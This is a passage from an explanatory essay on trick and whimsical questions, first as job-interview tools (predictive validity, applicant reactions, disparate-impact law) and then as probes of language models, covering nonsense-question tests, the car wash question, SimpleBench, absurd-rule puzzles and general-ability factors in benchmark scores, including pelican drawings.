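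The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because most of these researchers did not measure performance in ordinary work. Some used a laboratory task in place of a job, and others used a work sample or scores from an assessment centre, where trained observers rate people on a series of job simulations. These outcomes are useful, but like the test itself, they are short and people know they are being assessed.

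One sample of 245 people had overall ratings of job performance. Its correlation was only .01 for the original three questions and .05 for a thirteen-question version, compared with an average of about .33 in the other six samples. Even this sample's ratings apparently didn't come from supervisors, since Otero and colleagues note that their data lacked supervisors' ratings. One sample can't show that trick questions fail to predict everyday performance. But its outcome is the closest of the seven to the one used for the structured interview figures, so it is a good reason not to treat the .31 for trick questions as equivalent to the .31 for ability tests.

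These data can also be used to check the indirect method. Otero and colleagues estimated the correlation between trick questions and intelligence at .53, and used .44 for intelligence and job performance. If intelligence were the only connection, trick questions should correlate .53 × .44, or .23, with performance. The estimate from the seven samples, after correcting both measures for measurement error, was .36. Perhaps checking an attractive first answer helps people at work in a way that intelligence tests don't measure. The unusual outcomes could equally explain the gap. Either way, adding trick questions to an intelligence test raised the correlation with performance only from .44 to .465.

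The results for training were similar. Across 15 samples and 3,705 people, scores on trick questions correlated .27 with grades and exam results. An intelligence test predicted training results so much better that adding trick questions to it improved the prediction by almost nothing.

Testing whether open prompts predict job performance requires an outcome that measures creative work, which is hard to find. Erwin, Tran and Koutstaal (2022), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of four divergent thinking tasks*, compared students' scores on four such tasks, including uses for everyday objects, with the originality of their ideas in an introductory design course, where they had to propose products that would improve urban gardening or outdoor picnics. The assignment is similar to the spice rack question, and originality on it is a better outcome for a designer than a supervisor's overall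 rating. But designers also have to choose an idea, make it work and persuade colleagues to build it, and a correlation with originality in the course couldn't show how well a whimsical question predicts performance in the whole job.

### What applicants and interviewers make of them

Even if odd questions slightly predict performance, they can harm an employer by putting people off. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the puzzle interview lower for all four jobs tested, so the dislike wasn't limited to a job for which puzzles seemed especially out of place.

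Those participants were watching a recording or performance with nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't show how many real applicants would turn down an offer. Some applicants might enjoy the challenge. But an employer competing for good candidates has reason to care about the impression it makes, and the estimated benefit of one odd question is small enough that losing a few good candidates could outweigh it.

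In the study that linked a liking for brainteasers to narcissism and sadism, Scott Highhouse, Christopher Nye and Don Zhang had people rate how appropriate various interview questions were, including brainteasers such as how to explain a chair to an alien. PsyPost reports that those who rated the brainteasers as more appropriate also tended to be less socially competent and more inclined to rely on intuition in hiring. The researchers found the same pattern among 496 adults who had made a final hiring decision.

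Medical Xpress quotes Highhouse as concluding that brainteasers give "little information about the suitability of the job applicant" but plenty about the interviewer's callousness. His study can't support the first claim because it didn't examine candidates' answers or their later work. It also measured opinions about questions, not behavior in interviews. Many people presumably ask brainteasers because their own interviewers did, or because their company expects it.

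The link with intuition is more relevant to hiring. Dana and colleagues found that interviewers felt they had learned something even when the answers were random. Someone who trusts that feeling has little reason to compare candidates' answers with their later work, so they could keep asking a useless question for years. Bock suspected another motive, saying that brainteasers mainly serve to make the interviewer feel smart.

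### When the law requires evidence

US law doesn't require every interview question to be about the job. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use tests or diploma requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers unless it could show that they were related to job performance. Congress wrote this principle into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer whose brainteasers had this effect would need evidence that they were job-related, not just an interviewer's confidence in them. Puzzles that measure ability may have this effect, because Sackett and colleagues report an average gap of .79 standard deviations between white and Black test-takers on ability tests, compared with .23 for structured interviews. The gap for work samples is .67, but their connection to the job is easier to show. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal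 agencies to give cases based on unequal effects a low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute or stop applicants from suing.

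## Reading a language model's failure on an absurd or trick question

An employer can eventually compare a candidate's answer with the work that followed, but people who put odd questions to language models more often publish one ridiculous answer and conclude that the model can't reason. When a chatbot tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash, it may have reasoned badly, recalled the usual answer to a more familiar question, read the question in a reasonable way the tester didn't intend, or made a mistake it wouldn't repeat on a second attempt. Each explanation leads to different expectations about the model's other answers.

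### Nonsense questions put to GPT-3

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) tried to stump GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user typed. He started each session with ordinary questions and their answers, then added questions of his own. GPT-3 replied that the sun has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to say that a question was nonsense.

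Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was just continuing the conversation as the AI in it would, whether or not its answers were right. He added an introduction, with two examples, in which the AI says "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test of the same idea. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including one about how much red weighs, and missed one about the volume of a square. Lacker's questions had therefore partly measured the effect of his prompt, which didn't suggest that the AI could object to a question.

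The new prompt also caused errors. GPT-3 labeled seven of 36 sensible questions as nonsense, including five that nobody could expect it to answer, such as what the questioner had in his pocket. At first it also labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, apparently because both example questions beginning with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed this. But GPT-3 also labeled as nonsense a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, which resembled the nonsense example about jumping from Hawaii.

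The same dispute recurred in 2022. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 gave a date in October 2017. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, the LessWrong user rictic replied with another "yo be real" prompt, which often got GPT-3 to distinguish sensible questions from nonsense.

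Davis (2022), a computer scientist, suspected that GPT-3 was actually separating common questions from unusual ones. When he also let it answer "I don't know", it still called it nonsense to ask whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. He judged that GPT-3 could tell the categories apart better than chance, but not reliably.

A commenter on rictic's post explained why a warning makes nonsense questions easier to spot. Suppose one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To be 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If a third of the questions are nonsense, the evidence only has to be eight times more likely. A model might get that much from an odd pairing of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", without understanding the subject. GPT-3's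 success after a warning therefore doesn't fully answer Hofstadter, who asked his questions without one.

Hofstadter's own evidence was weak too. GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, so one silly answer made another more likely in the same session. He and Bender had also asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, but another commenter noted that someone had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, commenters reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt.

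### Meaningless and impossible requests in 2026

Models now differ widely in how often they reject nonsense. Arena reports that on BullshitBench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of nonsense prompts, compared with 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13% for DeepSeek V3.2. OpenAI's older GPT-4o clearly rejected 12%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted nonsense at least half the time before late 2025.

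These scores depend on a model's response style as well as on whether it noticed the problem. A model that points out a flaw but then tries to help is credited with only partial recognition. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that this confuses detection with a habit of refusing. It cites a correlation of .965 between models' scores and their agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is weak evidence because Sonnet rejected 91% of the questions, and other models could agree with it mainly by rejecting them too. A more serious problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

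Wu and colleagues gave 12 models impossible requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models scored below 30%. These figures also don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting requests to make a strong model fail.

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied anyway in 44% of its responses. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the new responses passed. For example, a model might plan how to carry water in a slotted spoon even though it can say that the water would run out. The plan still fails anyone who wanted one that works, but not because the model lacks the fact.

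### The car wash question

The car wash question has one right answer, so it is easier to score. Wunderlich asked 53 models the question once each, and 11 correctly said to drive (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, February 2026). When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time but right in six of the next ten attempts. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said to drive.

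Some right answers were also lucky. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because a walker burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten later attempts, it made the same argument but recommended walking each time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a way to detect such cases. A model could answer "drive" because of the hidden requirement that the car be at the car wash, or because it usually gives that answer. The researchers change one fact to remove the requirement. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" probably wasn't responding to the requirement in the original question.

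They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday choices and tested ten models on them. The score is the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, minus the share that respect it when it doesn't, so a model that always answers "drive" gets zero. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement every time it applied, but also in 18% of answers where it didn't, for a score of .82. It ranked first on the usual accuracy measure and fourth on this one. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 92% and 31%, for a score of .61. Human raters scored .87, but this is slightly inflated because the pairs were selected partly based on the raters' agreement.

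Li and colleagues also measured the preference for walking over driving at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving. If the need to bring the car had determined the answer, the models would have preferred driving at every distance. Six models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got the original question right, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

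This is good evidence that many wrong answers come from models applying a rule of thumb about short distances too widely. But they may do better with a different prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when the prompt contained only STAR (situation, task, action, result), a framework job candidates often use to organize their answers. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt written for a commercial product, the model answered correctly in 0 or 6 of 20 attempts, depending on the version.

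### SimpleBench and the age of a result

Failures on trick questions can also go out of date quickly. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including space, time and social behaviour, and some are deliberate tricks. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options and each model answers it five times. The benchmark's creator, Philip, wrote in *Simple Bench* in 2024 that people could score above 90% while leading models scored less than 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from that year, scored 41.7%.

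Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led with 86.6% on 8 September 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. Both scored above the human average of 83.7%, but that average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show whether the best models are ahead of people. Still, a conclusion about language models in general based on their 2024 scores would have been wrong two years later.

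SimpleBench's standard prompt also helps the model interpret the questions by describing it as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer". Without such an instruction, a model may score lower because it treats an everyday question as a mathematical exercise.

### Ordinary problems made absurd

Another way to test for recall is to change a simple problem without making it harder. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues did this in *Alice in Wonderland* and found that leading models could fail completely when only the numbers changed. In a problem of this kind, Alice has three brothers and two sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters each brother has. The answer is three, counting Alice and her two sisters. If Alice has four sisters instead, the same reasoning gives five.

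Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, object that such changes don't show which part of a problem causes the failure. Their method divides a familiar situation into symbols (people and objects), actions, rules and a sequence of events, then changes selected parts to make a world that is absurd but consistent. They applied it to a football penalty shootout in which each team takes five shots. A model reads the commentary and names the winner. In the absurd versions, a team might score by missing, or shoot the net at the ball, but the model still only has to count up to five for each team and compare the totals.

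They tested 14 models on 100 shootouts for each set of rules. Twelve were ordinary models, many of them old by 2026, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other two, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Version of the game | Average of all 14 models | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 96.4% | 81% |
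| Goals earn ice cream instead of points | 97.1% | 87% |
| Goals earn cars instead of points | 96.3% | 83% |
| Teams shoot the net at the ball | 96.1% | 82% |
| The lowest score wins | 95.2% | 76% |
| Misses score instead of goals | 90.7% | 48% |
| Misses score, and teams shoot the net at the ball | 90.3% | 55% |

Absurdity alone made little difference. Rewarding teams with ice cream or swapping the ball and the net barely changed the average, while rewarding misses lowered it by about six points. The reasoning models made no mistakes in any version, so the test is probably too easy to distinguish between current reasoning models.

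Google's Gemma 2 27B answered 81% of questions correctly under ordinary rules, but only 48% when misses scored. It may have been following the ordinary rules some of the time. A model that always followed them would be right only when the teams tied, which happens in about 25% of games if each shot is as likely to go in as to miss. A researcher could test this explanation by counting how often Gemma's wrong answers name the team that would have won under ordinary rules. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the models' uncertainty doesn't establish a bias towards the real world, and that models may have been wrong by chance.

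They also found that giving the models three solved examples lowered the average score from 94.6% to 81.8%. They interpret this as the examples interfering with rule-following, but scores under ordinary rules fell almost as much, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the absurd rules can't be the main cause. The comparison is also unfair, because the researchers drew the questions for this part from the half that had been harder for the models.

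The researchers describe the game as trivial for people but didn't test any. They tell each team to shoot five times and then add that a team can shoot only once in a match, so the instructions are not perfectly clear. The reasoning models' perfect scores show that the intended reading is easy enough to find, but in a harder puzzle, unclear instructions like these could cause many of the errors.

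### Insight or exhaustive search

A score also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used brainteasers that a solver can answer with either a short insight or a longer, more exhaustive method. Shockley's tennis puzzle is a simple example.

The brainteasers are written as long stories. Han and colleagues tested whether models could turn each story into a precise mathematical problem, outline a solution in steps, use hints, and fix their own work after seeing a correct solution. The models often found the creative solution, but sometimes used brute force when a shorter method was available.

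Adding up the matches in each round of the tennis tournament also gives the right answer, so brute force isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. It becomes a weakness when a problem has too many possibilities to check. Looking at the stages separately can also help explain wrong answers. A model that fails on the story but solves the mathematical version probably has trouble extracting the problem from the text. The written solution can't always explain the model's answer, since Sonar gave the same argument for opposite conclusions.

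### Checking each explanation

A tester who sees a wrong answer can try to separate the explanations with a few more prompts.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoning | State every necessary fact plainly, then add steps one at a time | The model still fails, and does worse as the steps increase |
| Recall of a familiar version | Change the detail that determines the answer | The model gives the familiar answer to both versions |
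| A reasonable reading the tester didn't intend | Have several people answer independently, then reword the question | People disagree, or the model succeeds once the wording is clear |
| Chance | Repeat the identical prompt in new conversations | The model is often right |

Li and colleagues ran a version of the check for weak reasoning. They added a clause stating the hidden requirement, for example that a couch is too heavy to carry, and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's colour. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, stating the requirement raised the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did, but the difference was no more than seven points for most of the models. In some cases, Llama could evidently use the requirement when it was stated, even though it had failed to supply it unprompted.

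To screen out unintended readings, the same researchers had five people judge each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the best action. The final set excluded 41 of the candidates. The car wash question might not have passed this test, since 28.5% of Wunderlich's respondents said to walk. Many of them were probably careless, but a few may have assumed that the car was already there.

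Testers should try any new wording or instruction on sensible questions as well as trick ones, because a hint can make a model treat both as tricks, as "yo be real" did with GPT-3. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most noticeable object or place in the question was missing. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the hidden requirement applied, but on questions where the requirement didn't apply, the model wrongly applied it 31 percentage points more often. The researchers also tried three milder prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a clear improvement, which was small.

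More than one explanation can be true of the same failure. A model may usually recall the familiar answer but sometimes overcome it, so that chance decides which answer the tester sees. Weak reasoning is the hardest explanation to establish, because a prompt nobody has tried might produce the right answer. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* points out that a model's answers can prove that it knows how to do something, but not that it doesn't. The more consistently a failure persists across clear wordings and repeated attempts, the more reasonable it is to expect it in use.

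### Finding a particular weakness

Odd questions are most useful when a tester groups them by the kind of mistake they provoke. Li and colleagues gave 14 models 142 questions with hidden requirements. The models scored an average of 61.5% on questions where something had to be physically present, such as the car at a car wash, and 82 to 93% on the other kinds, such as questions that depend on whether a shop offers the service. In the later set of pairs, models said to drive only 46% of the time on average when asked about crossing the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

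Two models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30% of traps where a tool lacked a necessary property and 63% of traps where an institution's rules excluded a substitute, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment. GPT-5.5 avoided 53% of the first kind and 46% of the second. In the football test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 100% on every version except the one where the lowest score wins, on which it scored 78%.

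A developer can act on results like these, for example by having an errand-planning assistant list what the user has to bring before it suggests how to travel, then checking the change on new pairs of questions. Someone choosing a model to review contracts would learn much less from the tyre question, unless models that fail it also tend to overlook unstated requirements in contracts.

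## Comparing odd prompts with general ability across language models

Someone choosing a model to review contracts could check whether the tyre question is relevant to contract review by giving both tasks to many models and correlating the scores. A high correlation might mean that both tasks depend on noticing unstated requirements, or that some models are better at nearly everything. Spearman's theorem would let testers use any odd prompt they liked only in the second case, because it requires language models to differ in a general ability like the one he inferred in people.

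### Finding one factor in a table of scores

Researchers look for such an ability in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They convert each column to standard deviations above or below its average and correlate every pair of columns. They then compute the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If it captures most of the differences and gives every benchmark a positive weight, a single number for each model summarizes the table well. Factor analysis is a similar method that first sets aside the variation unique to each benchmark.

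The first component captures a larger share of the differences when the benchmarks correlate more strongly. If *k* benchmarks all correlate *r* with each other, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. With five benchmarks, the share is 20% if they are uncorrelated, 60% if they correlate .50, and 90% if they correlate .875.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance and correlated above .76 with every benchmark. Both shares are higher than the 40 to 60% that Krakauer gives for people.

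Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain language models' benchmark scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac then found a single dominant factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, it accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac called it achievement rather than intelligence because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Ruan and colleagues reduced models' benchmark scores to a few components, which they used to predict performance on new tasks.

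The research group Epoch AI compared models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median correlation was .79 for benchmarks in the same category and .68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model that ranks high in one subject tends to rank high in others. But individual correlations can be very imprecise because some pairs of benchmarks may share only five models. With five models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .68 runs from roughly −.5 to .98.

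Individual models can also have unusual strengths even when there is a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component in benchmark scores and a second that was only just distinguishable from noise. The second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, seemed to combine strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. If that pattern is real, a Claude model could be more useful than a rival for long tasks and still do worse on a test that involves pictures.

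### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy for new models, so a simple average would be misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI adapted the method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores.

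The expected score follows an S-shaped curve. In a simple version, a model with capability *C* taking a benchmark with difficulty *D* is expected to score

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With *s* = 1, a model two units more capable should score 88%, and one two units less capable 12%. Models that have taken several benchmarks connect the rest. If models A and B took an old benchmark, and B and C took a new one, B's two scores help to show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method in full.

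The index is a convenient measure of general ability for a study of odd prompts, but its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the rest of the scale follows from those choices and the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. A tester comparing pelicans with the index should therefore correlate the models' ranks rather than their raw scores. The index also correlates strongly with the benchmarks that go into it, but Epoch AI points out that this is expected of a composite.

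### Size, data and date

A general factor in language models need not resemble human intelligence, because several simpler causes, most obviously model size, could produce it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores, and found that the dominant factor largely reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. This factor disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size separately. That statistical model also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an alternative that extracted components directly from the scores.

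Shared training data is another possible cause. Krakauer notes that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more from this text could do better on both history and programming without having a separate reasoning ability. Developers also try to improve on all the widely watched benchmarks at once, so scores could rise together for a reason that doesn't apply to schoolchildren's test results.

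Release date is a particular problem for the pelican test, because two tests that both track date closely will correlate even if they have little else in common. A partial correlation estimates how much of the connection remains among models released at the same time. If *r* is the correlation between the tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with release date, the partial correlation is

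(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If pelican drawing quality and mathematics scores correlated .80 with each other and .85 each with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date would be (.80 − .85²) / (1 − .85²), or .28. A tester who saw only the .80 would expect that, of two new models, the one that draws better pelicans would also be much better at mathematics, but the connection is weak among models released at the same time. The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the first correlation, and would be .64 if that were .90 and .10 if it were .75.

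Random error matters more after this adjustment. In the example, date accounts for about 72% of the variation in each test, leaving 28%. If both tests have a reliability of .90, error makes up 10% of the original variation, which is more than a third of what is left. Correcting for this error would raise the partial correlation from .28 to about .44. A test with a single drawing per model would be much less reliable, so it could easily hide a real connection between models released together.

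The adjustment can also remove part of a real relationship, since newer models may draw better because they are more capable overall. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose. The unadjusted correlation shows whether pelican drawings have improved along with general ability over the years, while the partial correlation is more useful to a buyer choosing among models released in the same month.

Krakauer adjusted his five benchmarks for release date, which accounted for between 47 and 72% of the variation in each. After he removed the trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the benchmarks still correlated .71 on average. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor in these models but not most of it, although 19 models are too few for a precise estimate. Model size and shared data could account for much of the rest.

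His evidence for specialized abilities beneath the general factor is weaker. After he subtracted the first component, the remaining correlations averaged −.24. Pure noise would give an average of about −.25, because subtracting an average from five tests makes what is left negatively correlated. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated .59, a more suggestive result that may mean some models are particularly strong at hard reasoning.

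### The pelican's record

Willison collected pelican drawings in October 2024 and called them junk. By mid-2025 he had about 30 drawings, and AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress* describes how he ranked them. He had GPT-4.1 Mini pick the better drawing in each of 500 match-ups and turned the results into chess-style ratings. The judging cost 18 cents. Each drawing was in about 33 match-ups, which is enough to rank the drawings roughly. The ranking is less informative about the models, because another attempt by the same model might have ranked quite differently. Willison also noticed that price was a poor guide to quality. A pelican cost 88 cents from OpenAI's o1-pro and about 4.5 cents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the difference in the drawings did not match the difference in cost.

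In early 2026, better models still seemed to draw better pelicans. On 12 February, Willison (2026) thought Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had drawn the best pelican he had seen. The same day, a small, fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drew an orange duck merged with its bicycle, while the full model drew a much better bird. But a week earlier, when the full model and Claude Opus 4.6 came out within about 15 minutes of each other, Claude's pelican was much better. Willison considered both models very good and struggled to find tasks that they could do and their predecessors couldn't. Models can evidently draw pelicans of very different quality without differing obviously in usefulness.

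On 16 April, the 20.9-gigabyte Qwen3.6 on Willison's laptop beat Claude Opus 4.7 on the pelican prompt. This reversal was more surprising because he thought the two models were far apart in ability. Willison doubted that Alibaba had trained Qwen for the pelican, but the result gave him "a little glint of suspicion", so he tried one of his secret backup prompts, the flamingo on a unicycle, and Qwen won again.

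The flamingo result makes it less likely that Qwen won only because it had been trained on the pelican prompt. It provides little evidence about general ability, because a model that is unusually good at drawing birds in code should win both contests. The result would also fit Epoch AI's second component if Claude's weakness at vision extends to drawing, though understanding a picture and writing code to draw one are different tasks.

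The less likely a reversal was, the more it should change a tester's mind. Suppose Opus was two standard deviations more useful than Qwen, compared with the other models available at the time. If single drawings correlated .70 with usefulness, the weaker model would draw the better pelican about 8% of the time. With a correlation of .50 it would do so 21% of the time, and with no correlation, half the time. The reversal is about six times as likely with no correlation as with a correlation of .70. But Willison had drawn pelicans with dozens of models by then, so an 8% event was likely to turn up eventually, and he wrote about this one because it was striking. It shows that the better model doesn't always draw the better pelican, but not that the correlation is zero.

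His later posts add several more comparisons. Some use an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models.

| Date in 2026 | Models compared | Evidence of general ability | Better pelican |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Willison thought both very good | Opus |
| 12 February | GPT-5.3-Codex and its small, fast version | The full model is larger | The full model |
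| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 and compressed Qwen3.6 | Willison thought Opus much more useful | Qwen |
| 6 October | Mistral Large 4 and Mistral Large 3 | 38 and 9 on the index | Large 4 |
| 10 November | Muse Wonder and Muse Ember | Wonder among Meta's most capable, Ember its smallest | About equal |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 61 and 54 on the index | Neon |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 61 and 60 on the index | Carbon |

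The stronger model drew better in three of these comparisons, each between models from the same company. Such models probably had similar training in drawing, so differences between their drawings are more likely to reflect general ability. Training can matter more when the models come from different companies. Willison says Google is the only company whose staff he knows have invested specifically in SVG, which could make Gemini's pelicans better than its general ability would suggest. In July, Castillo investigated the separate question of whether companies train on the pelican prompt itself. The Mistral models also came out ten months apart, so comparing them is more useful for tracking progress over time than for choosing between current models.

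A model's rank also depends on how much reasoning it is set to do. Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for about 4 cents at the "high" setting. One setting higher, it produced almost six times as much output and, in Willison's opinion, a pelican competitive with Neon's. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in November, and it drew a good pelican at its second-highest setting. At its highest setting, it used up 128,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) and returned no picture, so a tester who compared every model at its maximum would have ranked it last.

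By then the prompt was also becoming too easy to separate the leading models. Willison thought the November pelicans from Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon were all good. When nearly every strong model draws a good pelican, taste and luck account for more of the remaining differences, so the results correlate less with general ability, even if the prompt still identifies weaker models. The prompt still had some use, since the bicycle from GLM-5.4, a Chinese model he tried on 23 November, didn't look as if it would steer.

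Willison had already added a harder test, a 3D animation built with real map data in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. He thought Fable 5.2 and Carbon handled the transformation better than either GPT-6.2 model did. As with the pelicans, he knew which model had made each one, and he wasn't trying to run a controlled study. His record is good evidence that drawings improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, but it can't establish a reliable correlation with general ability among models released around the same time.

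### Creative models and capable models

Text prompts offer better data because researchers have given the same creative tasks to many models. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks in three domains. The divergent thinking tasks, such as asking what would happen if people suddenly lost the ability to sleep, resemble whimsical interview questions. The writing tasks ask for stories, and the logical tasks ask for unusual solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The researchers scored the answers for quality, novelty and diversity.

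Measures from the same task tended to agree closely, but those from different domains agreed less, and novelty was the least consistent. Surprising turns in a story correlated −.25 with unfamiliar solutions to programming problems. With 17 models, the confidence interval runs from about −.65 to .26, so the correlation is not evidence that the two kinds of novelty conflict. Hou and colleagues attribute the lack of agreement to differences in what answers are compared with. A new solution to a mathematics problem has to be correct and absent from a list of human solutions, whereas an unusual use for a bottle only has to differ from common uses.

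They conclude that strength in one domain rarely carries over to others. But in their published averages, the three domain scores correlate between .62 and .67 across all 17 models. Much of this correlation comes from combining seven large models with ten smaller ones that researchers can run themselves. Among the smaller models, writing correlates at about −.4 with the logical tasks, and divergent thinking barely correlates with writing (.14) or logic (.07). Among the larger models, the correlations range from .44 to .72. These groups are too small for precise figures, but they show how combining strong and weak models can make separate skills look like a single ability.

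Whimsical prompts testing divergent thinking separated larger models from smaller ones almost as well as writing and logic prompts did, although Hou and colleagues report that the larger models had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. The larger models averaged .73 and the smaller ones .66, a much narrower gap than in writing (.50 and .32) or logic (.65 and .41). But divergent thinking scores also varied less across all 17 models, so the gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 in the other two domains.

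Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found much stronger agreement in *AGC-Bench*. They tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks and averaged the results into scores for six domains, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance between models, which implies that the domains correlated about .78 on average.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hou and colleagues mostly compared individual measures, while Beaty and colleagues compared averages of about 11 sets of tasks. If every set correlated only .24 with every other, two averages of 11 sets would correlate about .78, while a single set would correlate about .49 with the general creativity factor. Most sets contributed about 50 items, so one whimsical prompt would be a much poorer guide to that factor than a whole set.

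The creativity scores also correlated with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (.62), and on a reasoning test in which models complete letter patterns in shuffled alphabets (.55). Among 42 open models whose size was public, the creativity scores correlated .69 with the total number of parameters. In people, the average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was only .25. The correlations for models may be higher partly because the models differed so much in size and age. Beaty and colleagues still found a single creativity factor after they removed differences in reasoning, and when they analysed tasks marked by formula separately from those marked by model judges. Neither check controlled for release date.

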